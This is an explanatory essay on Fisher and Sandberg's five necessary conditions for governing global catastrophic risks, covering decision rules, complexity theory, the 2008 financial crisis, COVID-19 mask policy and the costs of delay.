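# Necessary Conditions for a Safe Governance Space for Global Catastrophic Risks

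## What is a safe governance space?

A global catastrophic risk is an event or process that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide. The usual examples are pandemics, nuclear war, runaway climate change and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Governments have treaties, agencies and emergency plans for some of these dangers and almost nothing for others, and a small research field studies what arrangements would work better.

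Much of the work in that field starts from an institution the author already favours, such as a stronger United Nations, and asks how to apply it to the problem. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, call this a fatal logical flaw. Len Fisher is a physicist at the University of Bristol, and Anders Sandberg was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks. They propose looking at how catastrophic risks behave before asking what kind of governance could cope with them.

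Their argument has four steps. They review the risks and the principles that earlier writers proposed for handling them. They then describe both the risks and the world around them as complex adaptive networks, meaning webs of parts that adjust to one another with nobody in charge, so that a small change can spread and the whole can shift suddenly. From that description they derive five conditions that any effective governance must meet, and they finish by scoring fourteen existing proposals against the five. The conditions are these:

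1. *Recognition*: those who govern accept that certainty and top-down control are mostly out of reach, and that they are themselves part of the system they govern.
2. *Flexibility and speed*: they can decide quickly and change course, because the system may change abruptly and irreversibly with little warning.
3. *Integrated monitoring and action*: they watch the key features of the system and act on what they see.
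4. *Cooperation and coordination*: individuals, groups and states work together, since fast and well-informed action is rarely possible otherwise.
5. *Resilience and preparedness*: societies invest ahead of time in the capacity to recover from a sudden change or to adapt to it.

Fisher and Sandberg claim that each of the five conditions is necessary, meaning that governance cannot succeed without it. They do not claim that the five are sufficient to guarantee success, and they allow that there may be more necessary conditions. A passport, for example, is necessary for boarding most international flights but not sufficient, because the traveller also needs a ticket. A body that met all five conditions and still failed would therefore be consistent with Fisher and Sandberg's claim. A body that handled a catastrophic risk well without one of the conditions, such as any capacity for fast decisions,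 would count directly against it.

### Catastrophic, existential, governance

Writers disagree widely about how bad a global catastrophe has to be. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, the editors of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, required "serious" damage to human well-being on a global scale but did not include a number in their definition. Fisher and Sandberg start from that definition and add a threshold, which they credit to the same editors, that a risk is serious if it would probably harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of US dollars. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey of existing treaties and institutions, set the threshold at the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, currently about 800 million people. Baum and Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, refer more generally to significant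 harm to global human civilisation.

These thresholds differ more than they appear to, because Fisher and Sandberg count people harmed, while Rhodes and Kemp count deaths. COVID-19 easily meets Fisher and Sandberg's threshold but falls far short of Rhodes and Kemp's 10%. The 2008 financial crisis meets Fisher and Sandberg's threshold on cost alone. The choice of threshold also affects which dangers are included. Fisher and Sandberg list eighteen, including political polarisation, rising inequality of income and wealth, asteroid impacts and great power war. Rhodes and Kemp list eight direct hazards and treat ecological collapse as a driver of catastrophe rather than a hazard.

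A low bar for what counts as a global catastrophe gives governance theorists cases to learn from. Fisher and Sandberg's main worked example is COVID-19, which would not qualify under the 10% threshold. But lessons from a pandemic that killed well under 1% of humanity may not apply to an event that kills a tenth of it, when many governing institutions might be gone.

Fisher and Sandberg use the word "risk" more loosely than the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 reserved it for situations where probabilities are available and used "uncertainty" where information is too poor to yield any. They concede in an endnote that many global catastrophic risks are uncertainties in Knight's sense, but they keep the usual name because it is standard in the literature.

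Existential risks are a narrower and more severe category. Rhodes and Kemp apply the term to any risk with a plausible path to human extinction or to a drastic and permanent curtailment of social progress, and suggest that a global collapse could mark the lower bound. Because the curtailment must be permanent, a war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe by any definition, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. An existential catastrophe also doesn't have to kill anyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, gives the example of a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes.

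The International Risk Governance Council, an independent body that advises decision-makers on emerging risks, defines risk governance in *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009) as the identification, assessment, management and communication of risks in a broad context. This covers much more than governments passing laws. Rhodes and Kemp also deliberately take a wide view. Their survey centres on treaties and intergovernmental organisations, but they found that in some areas other people do most of the work. In asteroid defence, for example, a United Nations committee is at the core of the arrangements, while scientists and engineers in national space agencies and research institutes do most of the watching and planning.

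### The "space" in the title

Fisher and Sandberg never define "safe governance space". The phrase is in their title, but their argument does not use it. It closely resembles the "safe operating space for humanity", a well-known phrase from environmental science that Rockström, Steffen and colleagues introduced in *Planetary Boundaries* (2009). Fisher and Sandberg cite that work only as one of the sources for their list of risks, so the connection is inferred from the wording, though the inference is fairly safe. The older phrase is still in use. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) opens its chapter on Earth system stability with the warning that humanity is pushing the planet beyond the limits of a safe operating space.

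Rockström and colleagues started from the Holocene, the unusually stable period of roughly the last 10,000 years in which agriculture and complex societies developed. They asked which processes keep the planet in that state and how far humans can disturb each one. They distinguished natural thresholds, the points on a measurable variable past which the system changes abruptly, from boundaries, which people set at what they judge to be a safe distance from danger. Since nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie, they estimated a zone of uncertainty for each process and put the boundary at the cautious end. For atmospheric carbon dioxide, the zone ran from 350 to 550 parts per million, so they set the boundary at 350. They identified nine boundaries, quantified seven, and judged that humanity had already crossed three, those for climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle.

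They wrote that their approach set boundaries within which humanity could choose among many paths, but offered no roadmap for development.

One interpretation of Fisher and Sandberg's title is that a safe governance space is the set of all governance arrangements that meet every condition needed to manage global catastrophic risks. The conditions would then rule out arrangements rather than identify one ideal institution, so a world body, a loose network of agencies and a treaty system could all be in the space if each met them. This interpretation also allows for the five conditions being necessary but incomplete. In that case, an arrangement that fails any of the five is outside the space, but one that meets them all may still fail a condition that isn't listed. Fisher and Sandberg know of no existing governance system that meets all five.

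The analogy does not extend to measurement. An atmospheric scientist can measure the concentration of carbon dioxide and compare it with 350 parts per million, but there is no comparable scale for recognition or flexibility. Fisher and Sandberg score proposals with plus signs, some of them followed by question marks. Two careful readers could agree on all five conditions and still disagree about whether the World Health Organization, for instance, meets them.

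### Earlier rules for catastrophic decisions

Fisher and Sandberg review earlier proposals for general principles in this area. Most are decision rules for someone who already has the power to act and must choose among the options.

Bostrom's *maxipok* rule, which he offered in 2013 as a rule of thumb, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It differs from the older *maximin* rule, which is to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Suppose one policy leaves a 10% chance of extinction and another leaves 5%. The worst case under both is extinction, so maximin ranks them equally, while maxipok favours the 5% policy. Bostrom's objection to maximin is that it gives no reason to reduce a danger that nobody can wholly remove. Fisher and Sandberg still see some use for maximin with lesser catastrophes, provided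 there is enough information to assess the worst cases reliably.

Maxipok has its own trouble, and the clearest illustration happens to concern governance. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a future in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and lower the value of the future by 5% at all later times. The essay splits the effect of any action into two parts:

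*existential impact* = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b

*trajectory impact* = Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, x marks the action, and b marks the baseline of doing nothing useful. If K is 100 without a world government and 95 with one, the existential impact is (1.00 − 0.99) × 100, a gain of 1, and the trajectory impact is 1.00 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. The world government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 4, but anyone following maxipok would still vote for it.

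Bostrom defends his rule of thumb by arguing that likely futures may fall into two clusters, very good and very bad, with little in between. In that case, shifting the odds between them is nearly all anyone can do. The essay rejects this view. One invented counterexample need not refute a rule of thumb, but its numbers show why reducing extinction risk cannot be the only test of a governing institution, especially one that would be hard to remove.

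When there is too little information even for maximin, Fisher and Sandberg turn to the *precautionary principle*, which has stronger and weaker versions. In a mild version, from a 1990 ministerial declaration at a United Nations conference for Europe, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures to prevent a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

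The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong versions of the principle fail because they give no guidance. Regulation and inaction can both carry risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. In Fisher and Sandberg's example, failing to take precautions at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic may have caused many deaths, and so may later suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine as a precaution over safety fears. They also cite the philosopher Steve Clarke's version of the problem, in which caution might halt dangerous research that turns out to be the only route to a solution.

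Sunstein's own replacement, set out in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), restricts the idea to the worst cases. Under it, regulators should pay special attention to risks with catastrophic worst-case scenarios even when they cannot reliably judge how likely those scenarios are. He gave three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses; politicians delay without good reason when the costs of precaution come now and the benefits come much later; and risk differs from uncertainty, much as Knight had said.

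This principle is better aimed, but "pay special attention" gives little guidance. Fisher and Sandberg quote Sunstein's own admission that it is "lamentably vague". It does not specify how much information should trigger it, how much weight to give to costs, or how to use whatever evidence about probability exists. They find the same gap in the whole family of proposals, including layered schemes such as "defence in depth", none of which establishes when or how to act.

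The most specific answer they found comes from the risk analyst M. H. Faber, in *On the governance of global and catastrophic risks* (2011). In Fisher and Sandberg's account, Faber sets ten practical requirements for any scheme that manages catastrophic risks. It should:

1. model the system so that all the events that could cause losses appear together, with their links to one another;
2. account consistently for gaps in knowledge and for natural variability;
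3. represent the system at the scale that the decision needs;
4. measure large effects, such as those on economic growth and on future generations, as well as small ones;
5. cover decisions before, during and after the event;
6. standardise the way risk assessments represent systems;
7. allow for information that may arrive later, and keep future options in the calculation;
8. let separate assessments add up consistently into a larger picture;
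9. help to optimise decisions and to judge whether they are acceptable;
10. improve communication and record-keeping.

Some of this list anticipates the five conditions. Keeping options open for later information is close to flexibility, and planning for the period after the event is close to preparedness. But the list mostly describes good risk analysis. A government could commission studies that met all ten requirements and still lack an agreed signal for action and a body with the authority to respond to it.

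Fisher and Sandberg say they will show how Faber's ten requirements emerge naturally as principles for governing complex systems, but they never return to the requirements or match them to their own five conditions. Some would have been awkward to match. Modelling every relevant event and optimising the decision both depend on analysts being able to describe the system fairly completely, while the condition of recognition is based on the view that they usually can't do this for catastrophic risks.

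## Why might ordinary governance fail against catastrophic risks?

Fisher and Sandberg doubt that anyone can model a catastrophic risk completely, because of the kind of system they think such a risk belongs to. Their case against existing institutions has three premises:

1. The world's societies, economies and ecosystems form a complex adaptive network, and so do the catastrophic risks that arise within it.
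2. Nobody can reliably predict such a network or control it from the top.
3. Existing institutions mostly work by prediction and top-down control.

If all three hold, ordinary governance will fail against these risks even with ample money and competent staff. This is a much stronger claim than the usual complaint that governments are slow and short-sighted.

### Five features of a complex adaptive network

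Fisher and Sandberg list five typical features of these networks, and a pandemic has all of them:

- *Connectivity*: the parts form a network. Air routes and social contacts link people who have never met.
- *Self-organisation*: the parts adjust to one another and to their surroundings. Pathogens evolve, researchers learn from experience, and misinformation spreads alongside both.
- *Distributed control*: no single body directs the whole. Individuals, governments and international organisations each make their own decisions.
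- *Sensitive dependence on initial conditions*: a small early difference can produce a large later one, and the system may settle into any of several states. Infections grow exponentially, so a week's delay in spotting an outbreak can decide whether anyone contains it.
- *Emergent order*: nobody can work out how the whole behaves by studying the parts one at a time. A virologist who understood the pathogen perfectly still couldn't forecast the pandemic, because its course also depends on travel, policy and trust.

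*Governing complexity* (2021), the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of research on environmental governance, lists six features of complexity: self-organisation, emergence, networks, feedbacks, nonlinearity and uncertainty. Most of these overlap with Fisher and Sandberg's five, but the list omits distributed control and includes uncertainty, which depends at least partly on what the observer knows. A risk could therefore count as complex on one list but not the other.

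Much of Fisher and Sandberg's support for their first premise is a table that gives examples of the five features for each of their eighteen risks, and it is unclear how much such a list can prove. Hollway (2020), in *What makes a "regime complex" complex?*, examined the conditions that scholars usually give for calling a collection of international institutions complex, and found them necessary but not sufficient. If the same holds for catastrophic risks, finding features such as a network or some self-organisation doesn't establish that a risk behaves as a complex system.

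### Governors inside the system

Fisher and Sandberg use two further ideas from the investor George Soros, which they take from Eric Beinhocker's work applying them to complex systems. Governance is *fallible* because the world is too complex for those who govern to understand fully. It is also *reflexive* because those who govern are part of the system, so their actions change both the system and themselves.

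In Beinhocker's account, a reflexive system has many different agents revising their own rules at once, with effects out of proportion to their causes. A thermostat has feedback, since it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off once the heating has warmed it, but it is not reflexive because it always follows the same rule.

Fisher and Sandberg illustrate this with a diagram of amplifying and inhibiting feedback loops in part of the COVID-19 pandemic. The amplifying loops speed up change and make the outcome depend heavily on the starting point. The inhibiting loops can give the system two stable states or make it oscillate. For example, infections might rise until people stay at home, then fall, then rise again once people go back out.

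They also describe one loop in words. Some authorities were overconfident early in the pandemic, which people later took as evidence that the authorities didn't know what they were doing. Some of the public became reluctant to wear masks or get vaccinated, which raised infection rates. Governments responded with stronger measures, such as compulsory masks, which provoked public demonstrations.

This story is plausible, but the diagram is only a sketch. Each factor stands for a cluster of separate national and local factors, and the line colours show the direction of each effect but not its size, so the diagram can't be used to work out how much distrust added to the death toll. The loop also begins with an avoidable mistake, and officials might have weakened the loop by admitting their uncertainty from the start. The example therefore supports the need for recognition, the first of the five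 conditions, more strongly than it supports the claim that the pandemic was beyond control.

### Complicated and complex problems

Fisher and Sandberg rely on Pegram and Kreienkamp's *Governing Complexity: Design Principles for Improving the Governance of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2019) for the claim that existing institutions suit a different kind of problem. Pegram and Kreienkamp developed the argument further in 2020.

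Kreienkamp and Pegram (2020), in *Governing Complexity*, distinguish complicated problems from complex ones. A complicated problem can have many parts, but the relations between them are fixed, and experts can discover them. Their example is a jet engine, which a good enough engineer can take apart, understand and predict. In a complex problem, the parts keep adapting to one another, so studying each part separately misses the relations that matter. Developing, producing and distributing a COVID-19 vaccine was mostly a complicated problem, suited to experts, plans and a clear division of labour, while persuading people to take it was a complex one.

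Kreienkamp and Pegram argue that the postwar international order was built for complicated problems. The United Nations Security Council was meant to keep the peace between states, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to harmonise tariffs among industrialised countries. The design relied on defined roles, chains of command, specialist expertise and legal hierarchy. It worked well where states could isolate a problem, as they did with ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, but in their view it worked badly for climate change, where the top-down emission targets of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol did little to halt warming. They also argue that institutions have responded to more complex problems by adding procedures, which has made the institutions less resilient.

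This sorting oversimplifies some cases. Keeping the peace between armed rivals who watch and adapt to each other is very different from maintaining a jet engine. A simpler explanation for Kyoto's failure is that the United States never ratified it and it set no binding targets for developing countries. Disagreement between states about who should pay can cause a treaty to fail even when everyone understands the physical problem.

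A typology from ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, separates these two sources of difficulty. It recommends more analysis, coordination and adaptive learning where the system is complex, and more emphasis on legitimacy, trust and inclusive decisions where the people involved disagree. Kreienkamp and Pegram partly accept the point. They note that the World Health Organization (WHO) has no power to make states share information and rests on the mistaken assumption that states sincerely share a goal. A body redesigned to handle complexity would probably fail in the same way if it had equally little power.

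### How small changes become large ones

A simple model of a cascade shows why prediction is so hard in a connected system. Suppose one bank fails, and each failure causes *m* further failures on average. The first failure causes *m* more, those cause *m*² more, and so on:

*expected total failures* = 1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m), when m is below 1

| Further failures caused by each failure (m) | Expected total |
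|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Raising *m* from 0.80 to 0.84 increases the total from 5 to 6.25, while the same increase from 0.95 to 0.99 takes it from 20 to 100. At *m* = 1, the total grows without limit.

An analyst might estimate *m* at 0.95 and be wrong by up to 0.04 in either direction. That is good accuracy for a social system, but the expected total could still be anywhere from about 11 to 100, so the analyst would have little idea how bad a crisis would be.

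By the same arithmetic, cutting *m* from 0.99 to 0.95 removes 80% of the expected failures, and the regulator doesn't need to know which bank will fail first. So a system can be unpredictable but still controllable. Fisher and Sandberg's second premise combines unpredictability with uncontrollability, but the argument for unpredictability is much stronger.

The model leaves out a lot:

- It holds *m* constant, though frightened people change their behaviour during a crisis.
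- It treats the number of banks as unlimited, when a country with 50 banks can't lose 100.
- It hides differences between banks. An average of 0.99 could describe a system where almost every failure causes one more, or one where most cause none and a few bring down dozens.
- It gives an average over many cascades, most of which are small. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent chance events, then even at *m* = 0.99 about 37% of cascades stop at the first bank.

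The model also follows one fixed rule and never adapts, so small changes can have large effects even in a system that isn't a complex adaptive network.

### Haldane's argument from the banks

The most developed real case comes from Andrew Haldane, a Bank of England official who later became its chief economist. Haldane (2009), in *Rethinking the financial network*, a speech given seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, compared the financial crisis with the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS. In both cases, a modest event did enormous damage. SARS infected about 8,000 people and killed fewer than 1,000, but estimates of its economic cost ran as high as $100 billion. Net payouts on the contracts that insured against Lehman's default came to only about $5 billion, but after the failure the International Monetary Fund cut its forecast for global growth in 2009 by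 more than five percentage points.

Haldane attributed this to a property of connected networks that he called "robust-yet-fragile". Up to a point, links between banks absorb shocks because many banks share each loss. Past that point, the same links spread losses, and the system tips towards collapse.

Haldane's account includes much of what the cascade model leaves out. Banks that feared contagion hoarded cash, which left other banks short of funding. Some sold assets quickly, which pushed down prices and weakened everyone who held similar assets. A few highly connected banks acted as hubs. A network with hubs survives most random failures, since these tend to hit less connected members, but it can stop working when a hub is in trouble, so a long calm period is poor evidence of safety. Banks had also each diversified into whatever looked most profitable, and so ended up with similar assets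 and similar ways of managing risk. Between the start of 2007 and Haldane's speech, 23 of the largest European and American banks lost at least 90% of their market value.

Ignorance made all this worse. Haldane reported simulations of the price of insurance against default. In calm conditions, the number of other parties the insuring bank dealt with made little difference to the price. In a crisis, each extra party widened the range of possible prices, because buyers couldn't tell who was at the end of the chain. To fully understand one of the most layered financial products, an investor would have had to read more than a billion pages.

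One reason to be careful with this story is that the trigger may have been larger than it looked. Econlib (2009), an economics site, published the objection that Haldane's version implies the banks' balance sheets were basically sound, when the losses on them may have been real. Haldane's farewell speech, *Thirty Years of Hurt, Never Stopped Me Dreaming* (2021), gives this objection some support. He recalled that early in 2008 the Bank of England judged the banks' problem to be insolvency rather than a shortage of cash. If many banks were already insolvent, less of the crisis needs to be attributed to contagion.

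The other concerns ecology, which Haldane used to argue that diverse systems are sturdier. He reported that in coastal ecosystems, the collapse rate of fish species was as low as 10% where there were many species and as high as 60% where there were few. But ecologists have debated how diversity and stability are related for fifty years and, according to *Stability and Fluctuations in Complex Ecological Systems*, still don't fully understand it.

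Fisher and Sandberg quote a later speech, *Rethinking financial stability* by Haldane, Aikman and colleagues (2017), which warned that complex webs produce behaviour "near-impossible to predict, model and estimate". They take Haldane to be arguing that finance needs a new approach to governance, and they extend this argument to all global catastrophic risks. The speech's recommendations were less radical than this suggests. In *BOE Haldane*, a report for the news service MNI, Robinson described Haldane as wanting to extend and refine financial regulation instead of rolling it back. In the written version of the same title, Aikman, Haldane and colleagues (2018) presented evidence that regulators do better with a combination of measures than with any one alone, which is an argument for better measurement.

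Battiston, Farmer, Haldane and colleagues wrote that traditional economic theory could not explain the near collapse of the financial system, much less predict it. But rough estimates still helped once the crisis had begun. Haldane said in 2021 that his staff at the Bank of England had no practical way to value £6 trillion of British bank assets one by one, so they used market prices to estimate that the banks were about £100 billion short of capital. The government put in about £65 billion in autumn 2008, and Haldane judged the estimate good enough to save the banking system.

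Regulators then made banks hold more capital under the international Basel 3 agreement, with a surcharge for the most connected. Britain separated banks' services to the domestic economy from their other activities, and a new Bank of England committee took charge of system-wide risks. Haldane thought the Basel reforms resembled what complexity scientists might have proposed, but the changes overall fell short of his ambitions. He warned that in a complex, adaptive web the job "can never be done". The Bank's *Review of the analytical framework supporting financial policy* still describes financial policy as inherently complex, and its remedies include better risk assessment and data.

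Finance therefore gives good evidence that regulators who checked banks one at a time missed the main danger. Central bankers corrected this using models, committees and binding rules.

### Which risks fit the argument?

Fisher and Sandberg write that each catastrophic risk has "most or all" of the characteristics of a complex adaptive network, though only eight of the eighteen rows in their table give an example for every characteristic.

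| Risk | Fisher and Sandberg's entries |
|---|---|
| Climate change, biodiversity loss, food insecurity, pandemics, cyber risks | An example for all five features |
| Great power war | An example for all five features |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Question mark on emergent order |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | Connectivity varies by scenario; question mark on emergent order |
| Supervolcanoes, solar storms | Blank for distributed control and sensitive dependence |
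| Asteroid impact | Blank for connectivity and distributed control |
| Genocidal totalitarianism | Blank for three features; question mark on emergent order |

For asteroids, the argument applies to recovery but hardly at all to prevention. Two of the three entries in the asteroid row refer to how people would respond to the disaster. An asteroid doesn't adapt to what people do, and astronomers can calculate its orbit years ahead, so finding and deflecting one is close to a jet-engine problem. Feeding people after an impact, by contrast, would be a complex problem.

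Kreienkamp and Pegram also class asteroids as low in complexity because they are largely external to human systems. They class nuclear war the same way because it involves a limited number of key decision-makers. This is in tension with Fisher and Sandberg's full row for great power war, but the two can be partly reconciled. A few leaders control the decision to launch, and treaties and direct communication can reach them. The escalation leading to that decision is harder to forecast because each side keeps adjusting to the other.

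Kreienkamp and Pegram also differ from Fisher and Sandberg on artificial intelligence. They count "parasitic artificial general intelligence" among the complex risks, while Fisher and Sandberg leave the classification open. That hesitation seems right. The network description fits well if the danger comes from many companies and systems interacting, but badly if one system has seized control, because control is then no longer distributed.

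Kreienkamp and Pegram describe such mixed cases with the term *restricted complexity*, which comes from the French thinker Edgar Morin and which the political scientist Malte Brosig has applied to international relations. Systems of this kind are only partly open to their surroundings, events in them have several causes, and authority is dispersed but not absent. Complexity is therefore a matter of degree. Nobody can predict exactly what such a system will do, but observers can find recurring patterns and broad trends, and they can often isolate parts that behave predictably.

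Existing tools therefore still have a role. Kreienkamp and Pegram want them "supplemented", not replaced, whereas Fisher and Sandberg call for a totally new approach. The spread of COVID-19 is nonlinear, since infections grow exponentially, but places such as Hong Kong and New Zealand suppressed it for a time with border controls and other measures that they could tighten or relax, though these measures caused serious social harm and later outbreaks still occurred.

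SARS, which Haldane's own speech describes, is an even better example. The WHO had set up an international outbreak network in 2000. In March 2003 it issued a global alert less than two weeks after the outbreak in Hong Kong, and within another five days scientists from 11 laboratories in nine countries had formed a group to develop tests and share results. When Haldane spoke in 2009, nobody had reported a case since April 2004. A conventional United Nations agency had helped contain a danger spreading through a complex network. Successes like this are easy to overlook because an outbreak stopped early isn't recorded as a catastrophe.

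Restricted complexity is hard to apply in practice because someone must decide which parts of a problem are merely complicated. Kreienkamp and Pegram admit that the boundaries are hard to draw, and that officials often misclassify complex problems and make them worse by imposing mechanical solutions. Still, restricted complexity fits the evidence better than a blanket claim about all eighteen risks. The complexity argument is strongest for pandemics, climate change, ecological collapse and financial crises, where millions of people and organisations react to the danger and to one another. It is weakest where human behaviour doesn't affect the hazard, or where a handful of people make the decision.

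## How should decisions be made when a risk cannot be predicted?

In a pandemic or a financial crisis, officials have to choose before they know how events will unfold. Fisher and Sandberg's first two conditions concern that choice. Recognition is about what decision-makers believe they know, while flexibility and speed are about how quickly they can act and then change course. The two conditions are connected because an official who has claimed to be certain will find it harder to change course later.

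### Recognition

Fisher and Sandberg want those who govern to be "epistemically humble", meaning honest about the limits of what they can predict and control. They think the usual incentives discourage this humility. People like certainty, so politicians overstate how much they control, and the inevitable failures then damage trust.

Recognizing that a risk cannot be predicted is a reason to distrust confident master plans, but also a reason not to demand proof before anyone acts. In *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance*, Day (2024), at the United Nations University, argues that most big changes in global policy come only after decades of research have built a consensus strong enough to overcome vested interests. He thinks this standard is unrealistic for catastrophic risks because nobody can run the experiment more than once.

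Fisher and Sandberg contrast recognition with *legibility*, an idea from the political scientist James Scott's 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*. A state makes a society legible by simplifying it, for example with surnames, land registers and standard measures, so that officials can count and tax it. This is often useful. The trouble starts when officials mistake the simplified picture for the real thing. Fisher and Sandberg use a five-step summary of the failure by the writer Venkatesh Rao, in which the authorities:

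1. look at a complex and confusing reality;
2. fail to understand how it works;
3. blame the failure on the irrationality of what they are looking at;
4. invent an idealised version of how it ought to look;
5. use their power to impose that version, and destroy the old reality in the process.

Scott's best-known example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony thought of a forest mainly as a quantity of timber, and they replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce. The first crop was excellent. Later ones grew badly, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and animal life that kept the soil fertile. Because a spruce takes most of a century to mature, the foresters who made the mistake never saw the result.

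### Masks in the COVID-19 pandemic

Fisher and Sandberg briefly cite the changing policy on masks as their modern example. In the United States, for example, the Surgeon General told the public in February 2020 to stop buying masks, saying they were not effective for ordinary people. In April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings. In May 2021 the CDC told vaccinated people that they could stop wearing masks in most indoor places, and in July, as the Delta variant spread, it told those in areas with high transmission to start again.

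The early steps of the legibility failure fit this fairly well. Officials had thin evidence about cloth masks and about infected people without symptoms, and they separately worried that hospitals would run out of masks. They reduced all of this to the claim that masks didn't work for the public, and later replaced that claim with other simple rules.

The last step fits badly, since nobody destroyed a working order the way the foresters did. Some of the changes were also reasonable, because supplies improved, evidence came in and the virus changed. A government that kept its February advice would have done worse. Officials' mistake was presenting each position as settled. In February they could have said that the benefit was uncertain, that hospitals needed the supply first, and that they would review the advice in a month.

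Later evidence suggests that the truth was in between. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues found that promoting masks raised the share of people wearing them properly from about 13% to 42%, and reduced symptomatic infections, confirmed by blood test, by about 9%. The 9% is the effect of promoting masks in a community where most people still didn't wear them, not the effect of a mask on its wearer.

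Officials may lose less credibility by admitting doubt than they expect. In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues tested how communicating uncertainty affects trust, in experiments that included one on the BBC News website. Giving a number with a range around it reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings about uncertainty reduced it more. The experiments used facts such as unemployment figures rather than orders to stay at home, so they don't settle whether officials should admit doubt in an emergency, when some argue that frightened people need clear instructions.

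Fisher and Sandberg don't turn recognition into rules for institutions. Three requirements follow fairly directly:

- *Published uncertainty.* Forecasts should come with ranges and advice with a level of confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very likely" only for a probability of at least 90%.
- *Independent scientific advice.* Advisers should publish their evidence separately from the government's decision, so that outsiders can tell a scientific finding from a political choice. Britain's scientific advisory group for emergencies did not publish a list of its members until May 2020, weeks after the first lockdown began.
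- *Mandates that allow revision.* The rule that creates a measure should include what evidence would change it and when officials will look again. A reversal is then part of the plan and less of an embarrassment.

### How many responses are enough?

A mathematical argument for flexibility comes from the *law of requisite variety*, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. According to this law, a regulator needs enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it must counter.

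Suppose a health agency faces 12 kinds of outbreak and has 3 possible responses. Suppose also that no two outbreaks lead to the same outcome under the same response. Any particular outcome can then occur at most once for each response, so at most three outbreaks can end in it. However cleverly the agency chooses, the 12 outbreaks must spread over at least four outcomes:

*fewest possible outcomes* = disturbances / responses = 12 / 3 = 4

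With six responses, the minimum number of outcomes falls to two. The agency needs 12 responses to bring every outbreak to the one outcome it wants. Fisher and Sandberg describe the law as requiring more variety in the governance system than in the system it governs, but in this version equal variety is enough.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that no two outbreaks have the same outcome under the same response. But isolating the sick works against many different infections. If each response can bring up to four kinds of outbreak to the same outcome, the minimum number of outcomes falls to 12 / (3 × 4) = 1, and three responses could be enough. A few general-purpose measures can therefore replace many specialised ones. The law also covers only the number of outcomes, not how bad they are, so four different outcomes might all be tolerable. Because nobody can list every disturbance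 in advance, the law is more useful as an argument for keeping options open than as a way to calculate how many are needed.

Fisher and Sandberg report a stronger reply from Peters and colleagues (2019), who argue that people can cope with a complicated world by following a simple rule. Their example is the rice farmers of Bali, who have survived centuries of war and political upheaval with the rule "copy your most successful neighbours".

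Farmers who share a river face a trade-off in choosing when to plant. Planting all at once leaves downstream fields short of water, while planting at different times lets pests move from field to field. In 1993, Lansing and Kremer modelled 172 farming associations along two Balinese rivers. Each association compared its harvest with its neighbours' and adopted the planting schedule of whichever had the best harvest. Although no one in the model planned for the whole river, the associations soon formed blocks that planted together, much like the real ones that the island's water temples organise, and harvests rose.

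The real farmers also faced a demand for legibility in the 1970s, when the Indonesian government pressed them to plant new high-yield rice as often as possible, regardless of the temple schedules. Water shortages and pest outbreaks followed, and many farmers went back to the old system.

This case shows that good control doesn't always need an elaborate controller, but it is less reassuring about global catastrophes. The farmers have a harvest every few months, can see how their neighbours did, and lose only one field's crop if they copy badly. Humanity has no neighbouring planet to copy, and although countries can copy one another, in a fast crisis they have to do it before they know who succeeded. Sebhatu and colleagues found that most rich countries adopted similar restrictions within about two weeks in March 2020, and that the best predictor of whether a country did so was how many nearby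 countries already had. If the early movers had been wrong, nearly all the others would have made the same mistake, like the banks that diversified into the same assets before 2008.

As a compromise, Fisher and Sandberg suggest that variety is one way to be flexible, but that concentrating on a few key decision points where change can happen quickly may work better.

### The cost of delay

Speed matters because some harms grow exponentially. If harm doubles every three days, then after *t* days it is 2^(t/3) times its starting level:

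| Delay | Harm compared with the first day |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 2 times |
| 15 days | 32 times |
| 30 days | 1,024 times |

If harm starts at one unit and multiplies by 32 every fifteen days, it grows by 31 units in the first fifteen days and by 992 in the next fifteen. A committee that meets once a month could miss the whole period in which a small response would have been enough.

This formula implies that a week's delay multiplies harm by about five, but the effect is smaller in real epidemics. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry, in its 2025 report on political decisions, cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by about 48%, or 23,000 people. In that modelling, the delay roughly doubled the deaths. One likely reason for the gap is that many people began staying at home before the government told them to.

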